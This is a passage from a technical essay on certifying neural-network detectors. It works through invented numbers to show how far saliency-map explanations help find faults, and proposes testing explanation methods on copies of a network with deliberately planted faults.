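Engineers can learn from an explanation without trusting it. When saliency maps suggested that the charging-post detector was responding to pedestrians, the engineers could test this by showing the detector pedestrians without a post. If the maps had been wrong, the test would have shown that, and the engineers would have lost some time. The explanation helps engineers choose what to test, and ordinary testing provides the evidence. Explanations can be used for plausibility checks in the same way. A clinician who saw ethnicity at the top of the ventilator network's ranking would have good reason to stop and investigate, even if the method later turned out to be at fault.

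A certifier who receives a reassuring explanation has no such test to run. How much the explanation is worth depends on how often the method would have exposed a fault if there had been one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 detectors rely on the background, and that a method reveals this in 60% of them but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the sound detectors:

| | Map looks clean | Map shows reliance on background |
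|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty detectors | 8 | 12 |
| 80 sound detectors | 72 | 8 |

A detector flagged by the method has a 60% chance of being faulty, which is enough to justify further tests. A detector with a clean map still has a 10% chance of being faulty, down from 20% before the method was applied. That result is useful supporting evidence in a safety case, but it falls far short of showing that the detector has no unintended behaviour, let alone that it fails less than once in ten million landings. If the method produces clean maps equally often for sound and faulty detectors, as an edge detector would, a clean map leaves the chance at 20%.

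Manufacturers rarely know these rates, but they could measure them. A manufacturer could train copies of its network with known faults and have people who don't know the faults look for them using the explanation method. As with the tests on pilots, 29 successes out of 29 would support a claim that the method exposes at least 90% of such faults. The manufacturer would also have to test fault-free copies to measure false alarms. The claim would cover only faults like the planted ones, so a certifier would still need other evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant.
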